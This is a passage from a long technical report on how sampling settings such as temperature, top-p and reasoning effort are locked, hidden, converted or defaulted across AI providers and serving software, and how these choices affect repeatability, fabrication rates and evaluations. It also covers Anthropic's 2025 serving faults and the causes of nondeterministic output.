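Google applied its July change to the two new models and every later one. It also announced that future model generations would return an error instead of ignoring the settings. If Google has kept to that plan, Gemini 4 rejects them.

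Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* shows a similar change between model generations at a Chinese company. The table gives the default values, and developers cannot change those marked "fixed".

| Setting | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | fixed, no value given | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-p | fixed at 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answers per request | fixed at 1 | 1 (up to 5) | 1 (up to 5) | 1 (up to 5) |
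| Presence penalty | fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frequency penalty | fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are forms of repetition penalty. The presence penalty subtracts the same amount however often a token has appeared, while the frequency penalty grows each time the token appears. The limit on answers per request affects anyone who checks whether repeated answers agree, because getting ten answers from Kimi K2.6 takes ten requests, compared with two for the older models.

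### Errors and silent failures

According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation for a programming library, the newest Claude and OpenAI models reject requests that contain a forbidden setting. Gemini accepts the request but ignores the setting without warning, as does DeepSeek when it is reasoning. The documentation describes this as more dangerous than rejection, because the product seems to work while the developer keeps adjusting a number that has no effect.

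Cursor, a coding tool, had the first kind of failure. It kept sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, and every such request failed. After a user reported the error, Cursor's staff identified the cause in the thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. The fault stopped people from using the model, but it was easy to find.

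An intermediary can silently ignore a setting that the AI company's own interface would reject. Anthropic's interface returns an error if a developer sends Opus 4.7 a temperature of 0.5. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, but the temperature has no effect. OpenRouter treats Claude Sonnet 5 the same way.

Suppose a developer uses OpenRouter to ask Opus 4.7 the painter question at a temperature of 0, and the model's probabilities are those of the earlier example. The developer expects "Lyon" every time, but the model runs at the default temperature of 1, so "Lyon" comes up only half the time. A researcher who used OpenRouter to compare Opus 4.7 at temperatures of 0 and 1 could make a worse mistake. Both sets of answers would be generated at 1, and the researcher could publish the lack of a difference as a finding.

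Developers can check for this by setting the temperature to 0 and asking the painter question ten times. If the answers name several cities, the setting is probably not working. At a temperature of 1, all ten answers would name the same city only about once in a thousand attempts. The check needs a question on which the model's answers vary, since answers to an easy question would be the same at either temperature.

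Until 22 June 2026, nearly ten weeks after the release of Opus 4.7, OpenRouter also ignored its general reasoning-effort setting on Claude models instead of passing it on to Anthropic. Before that date, a developer could adjust both temperature and reasoning effort without changing the answers. A third setting, verbosity, controlled Anthropic's effort level throughout.

### The companies' reasons

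Google advised developers to leave Gemini 3's temperature at 1. It said that it had tuned the model's reasoning for that value and that lower values could cause looping or worse results, particularly in mathematics.

The first reason is plausible given how companies train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. The attempts have to differ for this to work, so developers usually sample them at a temperature near 1, and the model's probabilities adapt to that setting. A lower temperature then produces text unlike what the model learned from. Still, lowering it may not do much harm, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 hallucinated about as often at a temperature of 0 as at 1 in Fan and colleagues' tests.

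The evidence for the looping is better. Pipis and colleagues found that small reasoning models often looped at low temperature, and Roig found the same with long documents. Both studies used open-weight models, so the size of the problem in Gemini or Claude is unknown.

Looping justifies a warning about low temperatures, or a minimum value. It is a weak reason to forbid a temperature of 0.9, and no reason to forbid higher temperatures, which make loops less common. Anthropic had already used a narrower restriction. From May 2025, developers who turned on extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode, could choose any top-p from 0.95 to 1. Values in that range could do little harm. In the painter example, even a top-p of 0.95 removes only Marseille.

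Both companies also tell developers to use instructions instead. According to AI Beat (2026), Anthropic's view was that sampling settings were a poor way to control a model's behavior and that prompts are more reliable. Google recommends that developers who want more deterministic output put explicit rules in the system instruction, which contains their standing directions to the model.

The evidence favors this advice for reducing false statements. In Indukuri and Agrawal's résumé test, instructions not to invent information reduced false statements far more than any change in temperature did.

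Prompt instructions are a poor substitute for sampling settings when developers want the same answer every time. A prompt changes the probabilities, but the software still draws each token at random. Telling the model to reply with only the name of a city may stop it from adding a biography, but it does not make the model more likely to answer Lyon. Models also don't always follow instructions about how they operate. Anthropic found that asking Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, and told developers to lower the effort setting instead.

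*Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) reports Anthropic's other argument, that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. This is true, but developers still lose a setting that made answers nearly repeatable. The small differences in computation that make outputs vary at temperature 0 can change the choice only when two tokens are almost tied. On the painter question, Lyon leads Geneva by 20 percentage points, so greedy decoding would almost always give the same city, while sampling at a temperature of 1 gives a different city half the time.

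### What developers objected to

The fullest complaint is *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a post by an anonymous paying customer on Google's developer forum. Its best argument is that a single fixed amount of randomness cannot suit every product, and the developer is the person who knows how much each one needs. A program that extracts figures from invoices should give the same result each time. A game needs characters who don't repeat themselves, and a marketing team may want both a cautious and an adventurous version of an advertisement.

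Prompts can meet some of these needs. A marketing team, for example, can ask for three different versions. For invoices, structured output, which forces the reply into a fixed format, prevents many formatting errors that would crash the program reading it. But the model can still return different figures for the same invoice, so the objection to removing sampling settings is strongest where a business has to show that the same input leads to the same decision.

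The author also objects to the lack of notice, and proposes three to six months' warning and continued support through at least one major version. Temperature, top-p and top-k had been standard settings for years, and Google stopped honoring them on a new model without first announcing a timetable. The company had hinted at the change by advising developers to leave a setting alone on Gemini 3, but this was not a warning that the setting would stop working. Google's guide to the new models does include a checklist for changing old code.

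One of the post's main claims, that Google is the only major company to have removed the settings, is wrong. Its comparison table gives developers full control over Claude Opus 4.8, but that model had returned errors for non-default values since its release. Moving to a competitor is therefore less of a remedy than the author suggests. One person who replied had begun moving to GLM 5.2 and wrote that all the Chinese models still allow temperature and top-p, though Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's reasoning mode are exceptions.

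The post also argues that safety researchers need to test models at many temperatures. Older research found that unusual sampling settings can weaken a model's safety training. This finding could equally be a reason to lock the settings, and the author assumes safety was one of Google's motives. Locking them stops customers from exploiting the weakness through Google's service, but it also stops outsiders from checking how much a change in Google's defaults would matter.

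One proposal is to reconcile the two aims through tiers of access, giving free users a limited temperature range and verified, paying developers the full range. A provider that already knows its business customers could do this fairly easily, but it would have to keep testing its models at settings most customers never use.

### Effort is a different control

The main control companies now offer is the effort setting, which Google calls the thinking level. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a model at low effort will still think about a hard problem, but for less time than at higher levels.

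Effort also affects what the model does besides thinking. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that, in the company's coding tool, effort influences how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before asking for more information. Effort has little effect on the length of Fable 5.2's replies, so developers have to control length through the prompt.

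Temperature changes how the software draws from the model's probabilities, while effort changes the probabilities themselves by changing how much text the model writes before answering. Suppose the painter was born in Geneva, and the model first writes down what it learned in training about the painter's family. This might raise the probability of Geneva from 0.30 to 0.60 and make it the leading answer, whereas temperature can't change which answer leads. At a temperature of 1, the model would still name another city 40% of the time, so more effort can improve an answer without making it repeatable.

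No published test appears to have measured fabrication at each effort level while holding everything else fixed. The closest evidence is Sun's finding that a small Llama model answered more trivia questions correctly when told to reason first. But that experiment compared some reasoning with none, used a much weaker model, and measured correct answers instead of invented ones. More reasoning might also lead a model to guess when it would otherwise have abstained.

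Effort is most likely to affect fabrication by changing how much a model checks. Anthropic warns that in long tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort. Google recommends a medium or high thinking level when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite works on its own with tools, because it may otherwise stop using them too soon. Skipping searches could lead to more fabrication, since web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in Fan and colleagues' test. If low effort made such a model skip the search on one question in five, its rate would rise from about 30% to 36%, a much larger change than any the study found between temperatures.

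The hidden-default problem also applies to effort settings. Anthropic set the default to high for Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5, so a developer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without choosing a level gets less effort. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as it does on Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. Studies therefore have to report both the model and the effort level, though levels with the same name may still not be equivalent across companies.

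### Harder to evaluate

Fan and colleagues could compare temperatures for Claude Opus 4.5 because it still accepted the setting, but they had to run OpenAI's models at OpenAI's default. The error message for GPT-5 nano gives that default as 1, but it doesn't show whether the servers also apply top-p, top-k or some other rule. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of such a model's hallucination rate comes from decoding. Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't let developers choose a temperature either, so the Claude comparison can't be repeated on it.

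Locked settings also make ordinary tests noisier. Many researchers run tests at a temperature of 0 because greedy decoding gives nearly the same score each time. At a temperature of 1, the score depends partly on luck. If a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly half the time, the standard error from random draws is about 1.6 percentage points. That is larger than most differences between temperatures of 0 and 1 in the studies of large models. Averaging ten runs reduces the error to 0.5 points but costs ten times as much. The noise is smaller for models that nearly always give the same answer.

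The provider can also change a hidden default, which an outside researcher would easily mistake for a change in the model. When Anthropic lowered its default top-p in May 2025, it announced the new value and let developers restore the old one, so a researcher could run the same test at both values. If a provider made that change to a model with locked settings, a researcher could at most notice that the results had shifted.

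Open-weight models avoid these problems, but most businesses and consumers use other models. Another solution would be to give researchers special access. Anthropic already lets researchers apply to keep using retired models, including Opus 4.1, which accepts a custom temperature. The same program could let approved researchers change the settings on current models.

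## Default settings in open-weight models and chat products

Developers who use an open-weight model can usually choose its temperature, top-p and top-k. If they don't, a default applies, which may come from the model's publisher, the serving software, the hosting company or the application. These defaults often differ. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025, ran at a temperature of 0.3 in DeepSeek's own app, while two other hosts used 0.6 and 0.7.

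In its autumn 2026 report, Hugging Face counted more than 3 million public models on its platform. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek were among the most popular. Developers had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen alone, and each can come with its own default settings.

### Where a missing temperature comes from

Suppose a developer sends the painter question to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, hosted by Together AI, without any sampling settings. Together AI's help page *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* refers developers to the model's generation_config.json file for the defaults. In this file, which Meta publishes with the model, the temperature is 0.6 and top-p is 0.9. If the model's probabilities are those of the earlier example, Lyon and Geneva have a combined probability of just over 0.90 at that temperature, so top-p removes Turin and Marseille,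 leaving Lyon with 0.70 and Geneva with 0.30.

A developer's own values normally override the file, but only for the settings the developer sends. According to Modular's documentation, its serving software uses the user's value first, then the publisher's file, then its own default. If the developer sets only a temperature of 1, the top-p of 0.9 still comes from the file and still excludes Marseille. A study that reports only its temperature may therefore omit part of the decoding rule.

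The publisher's file can even cancel a setting that the developer sends. In early 2025, the file for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, set top-k to 1. This left only the most probable token to choose from, so changing the temperature had no effect unless the developer also changed top-k.

Whoever runs the server decides whether to use the file. vLLM, the serving program in Roig's tests, loads it by default. The operator can set vLLM to ignore the file or override individual values, such as the temperature.

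vLLM's default used to be the opposite. An example for an earlier version, vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, ignored the file unless the programmer asked for it, to stay consistent with the version before. In later documentation, vLLM applies the publisher's values automatically and tells users that this gives the best results in most cases. An upgrade alone could therefore change a model's answers. For Llama 3.3 on the painter question, the chance of "Lyon" would rise from 0.50 to 0.70, with the same model and the same request.

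If the publisher provides no values, the software uses its own. vLLM's fallback temperature is 1, according to *sampling params*, Mintlify's copy of the vLLM documentation. Mintlify's *generation config* gives the same value for Hugging Face's Transformers, which uses it only when random sampling is switched on and otherwise uses greedy decoding.

Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, uses different fallback values. Its *Modelfile Reference* lists a temperature of 0.8, a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.9. A model's Modelfile, which serves much the same purpose as Meta's file, can override them. These fallbacks give "Lyon" a probability of 0.57, compared with 0.50 at vLLM's temperature of 1 with no other limits.

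Another Ollama default, the maximum length of text the model can use, could matter more for questions about documents. The same reference lists it as 2,048 tokens. The shortest document sets in Roig's study were about 16 times as long, so most of their text would not fit. A user who noticed invented answers might lower the temperature when the problem was that the model never received the relevant page.

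### Services and applications in between

Many requests also pass through an intermediary such as OpenRouter. In June 2026, OpenRouter told developers that it would set the temperature to 1.0 if a request didn't specify one. According to its November documentation, OpenRouter instead leaves the setting out, so the host applies its own default, and the 1.0 listed there is only the conventional value. It is unclear whether OpenRouter changed its software or corrected its description. Under the newer rule, two requests without a temperature could run at different temperatures if OpenRouter sent them to different hosts.

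An application can set the temperature before its request reaches the model provider. According to Roo Code's *model temperature*, the coding assistant sends a temperature of 0 to most models and 0.3 to DeepSeek R1 and some other reasoning models. Users who don't change this setting therefore get greedy decoding from most models, even if the publisher recommends otherwise. Real Python notes that Anthropic rejects any temperature other than 1 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so a temperature of 0 cannot work with those models.

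Roo Code sets its default temperature to 0 to make output as predictable and precise as possible. It tells users that accuracy depends on the model's training and the clarity of the prompt, not on temperature, which is close to what researchers found when they tested large models on factual questions. Reasoning models may repeat text endlessly at a temperature of 0, as Pipis and colleagues showed with small models.

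### One model at several temperatures

Hosts can run the same model with very different default settings, as with DeepSeek-V3-0324. In its model card, the description that accompanies a downloadable model, DeepSeek reports setting the temperature to 0.3 on its own website and app. It calls this the most suitable value, but the card includes no test results. The hosting company Inference.net reproduces the card on its page *DeepSeek V3 0324*.

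Replicate's *deepseek-v3* offers the same model with a default temperature of 0.6, and its page also reproduces DeepSeek's recommendation of 0.3. Atlas Cloud's *DeepSeek V3 0324* gives a default of 0.7. The table applies these temperatures to the painter question, assuming the same underlying probabilities and no other limits. The last column gives the entropy over the four cities, which the semantic entropy method uses to detect unreliable answers.

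| Where the model runs | Default temperature | Chance of "Lyon" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website and app | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Replicate | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Atlas Cloud | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

These differences probably have little effect on the model's average accuracy, because it has 685 billion parameters and large models are about equally accurate at any temperature from 0 to 1. The differences have a larger effect on how consistent the answers look. Two answers in a row would both be "Lyon" 69% of the time at 0.3 but 35% at 0.7. A system that flags questions whose answers have an entropy above 0.8 would flag this one at Replicate's and Atlas Cloud's settings but not at DeepSeek's, although the model has the same information about the painter in each case.

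### DeepSeek's conversion of the temperature

DeepSeek had a problem with developers who never changed the default. Many sent requests at a temperature of 1, while DeepSeek preferred 0.3. It could have lowered the default, but that would not have affected developers whose code sent a 1 explicitly. DeepSeek instead converted every temperature it received through its own developer service:

$$T_{\text{model}} = \begin{cases} 0.3 \times T_{\text{sent}} & \text{if } 0 \le T_{\text{sent}} \le 1 \\ T_{\text{sent}} - 0.7 & \text{if } 1 < T_{\text{sent}} \le 2 \end{cases}$$

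Both formulas give an actual temperature of 0.3 when the number is 1. Raising the number by 0.1 raised the actual temperature by 0.03 below that point and by 0.1 above it. The next table shows the effect on the painter question.

| Temperature sent | Temperature used | Chance of "Lyon" | Chance without the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
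| 1.7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

A developer had to set the temperature to 1.7 to get the model's own probabilities. Anyone who used the service to compare temperatures of 0 and 1 was actually comparing 0 and 0.3, and would have underestimated the effect of temperature. Methods that measure disagreement between samples would also have detected less of it than at a true temperature of 1.

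The conversion made it risky to copy settings from one host to another. Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a copy of DeepSeek's advice from February 2025, suggests a temperature of 0 for coding and 1.3 for conversation. The conversion changed 1.3 to 0.6, but a host that uses the number as sent applies 1.3, which is high enough to cause nonsense. In the earlier example of a right token with a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 irrelevant ones, the right token's probability is above 0.999 at a temperature of 0.6 but only 0.39 at 1.3.

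DeepSeek disclosed the conversion formula in the card for the downloadable model, which developers who only used its paid service had little reason to read. The formula did not apply to people who downloaded the model unless they built it into their own software.

### Does the conversion still apply?

The conversion has probably ended, or at least lost most of its importance. In the model card for the next version, V3.1, DeepSeek no longer mentions it and recommends no temperature. For the 31 July 2026 version of V4 Flash, DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 1 to people who run the model themselves. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists the same value for the larger V4 model. If DeepSeek now considers 1 the right temperature, it has no obvious reason to convert 1 to 0.3.

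| Model | Publisher's temperature | Publisher's top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.3 | none given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 version | 1 | 0.95 for agent tasks, otherwise 1 |

In agent tasks, a model works through many steps, often with tools such as a search engine. The temperature change from 0.3 to 1 may reflect the growing role of reinforcement learning, in which companies usually sample at a temperature near 1.

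On DeepSeek's own service, temperature now usually has no effect, because the models reason by default and the setting doesn't apply in that mode. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* page documents this, as does the newest version of the page, *思考模式* ("Thinking Mode"), which adds more detail on top-p.

With reasoning on, the Flash model accepts a top-p between 0.95 and 1 and raises anything lower to 0.95. With reasoning off, its top-p is always 1. V4 Pro accepts the developer's top-p only when reasoning is off. With reasoning on, it uses 0.95 if the developer has enabled tools and 1 if not. Adding a search tool to test whether it reduces V4 Pro's false statements with reasoning on would therefore also change top-p. The difference in sampling is small, since a top-p of 0.95 removes at most 5% of the probability at each step.

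The page doesn't mention a conversion of the temperature when reasoning is off. Outsiders could test for a conversion because DeepSeek publishes the model. They could run V4 Pro themselves to find its exact probabilities for a question like the painter's, then send the question to DeepSeek 100 times at a temperature of 1. "Lyon" should appear about 50 times without a conversion and about 83 times with the old one, a gap far larger than the standard error of 4 or 5 answers. The same test works on any host, though a host that runs a compressed copy of the model would also get slightly different probabilities. Outsiders have to run the model themselves, which is expensive for V4 Pro because it takes up almost 900 gigabytes, and impossible for a closed model.

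Other hosts may handle temperature differently for the same model. Tencent Cloud's *DeepSeek API Guide*, updated in August 2026, lists an adjustable temperature from 0 to 2 for DeepSeek V4, with a default of 1. If an application sends a temperature of 0, a host that applies the setting will use greedy decoding, but DeepSeek will ignore it whenever the model is reasoning.

### Settings in chat products

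In a chat product, the company chooses all the sampling settings for the user. DeepSeek's model card for V3-0324 is unusual because it includes the temperature and system prompt used on the company's consumer website and app.

Those instructions probably influenced false statements more than the temperature did, since prompt wording mattered much more than temperature in Indukuri and Agrawal's résumé test. DeepSeek's English prompt for questions with web search included instructions to evaluate the search results, because some might be irrelevant, and to cite them. For lists, it included an instruction to avoid content that the results did not provide. These instructions should help keep answers consistent with the search results. But the prompt had no instruction to admit when the results contained no answer. It also included an instruction to make creative work such as essays as long as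 possible, and a longer text has more room for mistakes.

In 2023, Microsoft let users of Bing Chat choose between modes called Creative, Balanced and Precise, which it has since withdrawn. A company can build such modes by changing the temperature, the instructions or the model, so a user who got a better answer in Precise mode could not tell which change had helped. The name "Precise" could also mislead users, because a mode that only lowered the temperature would make answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

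A menu of modes gives users some control without requiring them to understand sampling. The menu would be more useful for factual questions if the modes changed settings that affect accuracy more than sampling does, such as whether the model searches the web or how readily it answers "I don't know".

### What companies could disclose

DeepSeek's 2026 documents show both good and poor disclosure. In the card for V4.1-Flash, which the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces, DeepSeek reports test scores at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. It also tested the finished model at a reasoning effort of 100 on a scale from 1 to 100. For coding tasks, the card lists the testing software and the maximum text length.

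According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, a server with no reasoning settings uses a reasoning effort of 50. A tester who matched DeepSeek's temperature and top-p but left the effort alone would be testing the model at half the published level. If the score came out lower, the tester might wrongly blame the host or suspect DeepSeek of exaggerating. Requesting "high" would not fix this, because the guide warns that such a server also runs "high" at 50, which does not match DeepSeek's own service.

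The formal documentation for V4, which DeepSeek (2026) published in April, covers the model's design, size, licence and training data but contains no sampling settings. Its headings closely match the documentation form that accompanies the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The section on integrating the model into other systems, where recommended sampling settings would fit, refers readers to DeepSeek's developer documentation and Hugging Face. The settings are therefore public, but readers have to know where to look and which version of the model they apply to.

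Disclosing settings mainly helps other people repeat a test. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 usually moves a large model's accuracy by no more than a point or two, so an undisclosed temperature setting is unlikely to explain a large gap between two models. It could explain a small gap, and companies often compete over small gaps. Disclosure matters more for measures of consistency, because the same model can score very differently at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7.

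Disclosure also helps developers notice when a company changes how a setting works. In mid-2026, DeepSeek treated requests for low effort on V4 Pro as requests for high effort. It announced in a footnote that this would change in early August, and in the newest documentation "low" means low effort. A developer who had been sending "low" all along would then have received less reasoning without changing any code. The footnote gave developers a chance to test again before the change, but anyone who missed it might have concluded that the model itself had become worse.

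There are reasonable objections to requiring this information in official documents. Most readers could not make use of a top-p value, and some would wrongly conclude, for example, that a model at temperature 0.3 must be more truthful than one at 1. The values can also go out of date within months. DeepSeek recommended a top-p of 1 when it released V4 Pro in April, but by the 13 August version it recommended 0.95 for agent tasks.

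Both objections apply more to long documents written for people than to short machine-readable records. For open-weight models, generation_config.json is already such a record. It is distributed with the model, and the publisher can update it with each version. But it contains only the publisher's recommended values, and a host or an application can replace any of them.

Hosts could return the settings they actually used with every answer, including the effort level and any limits they had imposed. A developer who sent DeepSeek a temperature of 1 in March 2025, for example, would have seen in the reply that the model ran at 0.3. Most users would never see this record, but developers could store it and check it when answers changed, and researchers could publish it with their results.

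## Sampling faults at Anthropic in 2025 and other serving errors

A record of the settings used for each answer would not reveal a fault in the software that applies them. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse, although the models' parameters had not changed. Two of the faults affected the choice of tokens. Much smaller differences in computation explain why a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt at a temperature of 0, but researchers have found that these differences have little effect on average accuracy.

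### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs. The table is based on Anthropic's engineering report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8%, rising to 16% at the peak on 31 August | 4 to 18 September |
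| Wrong tokens given a high probability | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | not given | 2 September |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | not given | 4 to 12 September |

The routing error, which did not involve decoding, sent some requests to servers Anthropic had set up for texts of up to a million tokens. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August made the error far more common. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

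In the second fault, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and syntax errors appeared in code. Top-p offers little protection against such a fault because it keeps whichever tokens have the highest probabilities. A low temperature would make a wrong token even more likely to be chosen whenever it had the highest probability.

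The third fault, by contrast, could remove the most probable token. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates it from 26 August to 5 September and lists Sonnet 4 among the affected models. Engineers later could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code from that model as a precaution.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

The third fault grew out of an older one. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of 0. The cause was inconsistent rounding. Claude's next-token probabilities are 16-bit numbers, which keep only two or three significant digits, while the TPU's processor natively uses more precise 32-bit numbers.

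A simplified version of the painter example shows how this can eliminate the leading answer. Suppose Lyon's exact probability is 0.501.

1. The code calls for 16-bit probabilities, which round 0.501 to 0.500.
2. To save time, the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, skips the rounding in one operation. That operation finds a highest probability of 0.501.
3. A second operation looks for the token that reaches this maximum, but it uses the rounded values. Lyon's 0.500 falls short, so Lyon drops out.

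Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 it deployed new sampling code that handled the rounding directly, so it removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking a separate bug in approximate top-k, a faster way to find the most probable tokens than sorting the whole vocabulary, which is slow when a model is spread over many chips. Approximate top-k was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For some batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

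Unlike a high temperature, such a fault does the most harm when the model gives the true answer a very high probability. If that probability is 0.99, ordinary sampling almost always produces the answer, whereas dropping it leaves only tokens that together held 1%. The fault can improve accuracy when the most likely answer is wrong. If decoding drops Lyon at a temperature of 1, Geneva's probability rises to 0.60, Turin's to 0.30 and Marseille's to 0.10, so the answer is correct more often if the painter was born in Geneva.

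### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because test scores are noisy. Even if the routing error had made every affected answer wrong, a rate of 0.8% would have lowered a test score by at most 0.8 percentage points, half the standard error of the 1,000-question test in the earlier example. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and nobody immediately connected the surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change.

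Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved some further calculations to 32-bit numbers, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It added tests for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use. It also warned that the exact version might treat tokens near the top-p cutoff slightly differently, so some developers might want to adjust their top-p. Developers using Opus 4.7 or a later model could not adjust it.

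The report does not measure factual accuracy before, during or after the faults. The symptoms it describes are stray characters and broken code. Dropping the most probable token must sometimes have made a true statement false, but the report does not give the number of affected requests or the number of tokens dropped in each. If the fault affected one token in 10,000, for example, about 5% of 500-token answers would contain at least one forced substitution, and many of those substitutions would change only the wording.

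### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

The small differences in computation that can change an answer at a temperature of 0 also come from rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down at each step. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. The order of addition can therefore change a logit slightly, and if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one has the higher logit.

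*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the same request can get different answers because the batch size varies. A server processes many customers' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. But no customer controls what other customers send, so the result seems random to each of them. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but running the same matrix multiplication on a GPU repeatedly gives exactly the same result.

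Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3 235B 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and in "New York City" in the other 8.

Both versions are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment did not check the rest of the text for errors, so it measured repeatability, not accuracy. The result does not suggest that a busy server gives worse answers, so it is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the company never lowers quality because of demand. Answer length matters a great deal here, because a long biography has hundreds of places where two wordings could be almost equally likely.

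Rounding also matters when tokens are not nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of chip and found that they varied noticeably when they were between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all near 0 or 1. At temperatures above 0, this variation slightly changes the chance of drawing each token.

### The price of repeatable answers

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but generation was slower. In a test with the smaller Qwen3 8B, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens, a first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds.

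LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another serving program, soon adopted the method. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%. The method can also slow responses for customers who don't need repeatable answers. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required a repeatable answer cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why companies mostly use the method for debugging. Faster approaches are appearing. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size of the calculations instead of rewriting them, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the original method.

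vLLM's version is off by default and needs fairly recent Nvidia chips, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. The example on that page uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, a number that determines the random draws, so repeatability doesn't require greedy decoding. A provider that locks the temperature at 1 could still give the same answer to the same request by accepting a seed and fixing the order of addition. The answer might still depend on the seed, so the painter question could return "Lyon" every time with one seed and "Turin" every time with another.

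Besides batching, output can also vary because serving programs store their calculations for the start of a conversation and reuse them when the next message arrives. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 multi-step tasks that required tools, sending requests one at a time at a temperature of 0. Repeated runs without reuse matched in every token, but turning reuse on changed the text Qwen2.5 7B produced in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model was compressed from 16 to 4 bits per parameter. On school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in average accuracy.

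### Different serving software, different scores

Changing the serving program can have larger effects. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on up to six programs with the same parameters, prompts and chips, at a temperature of 0 and one request at a time. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst programs.

| Model | Short factual questions | School mathematics |
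|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The gaps on factual questions are small, partly because the models scored only 2% to 29% on them, which left little room for a drop. The two large gaps in mathematics both came from low scores on Ollama. Rounding only partly explains the gaps. Pape and colleagues also found that some programs adjust the logits by default, a difference in decoding that a user could correct.

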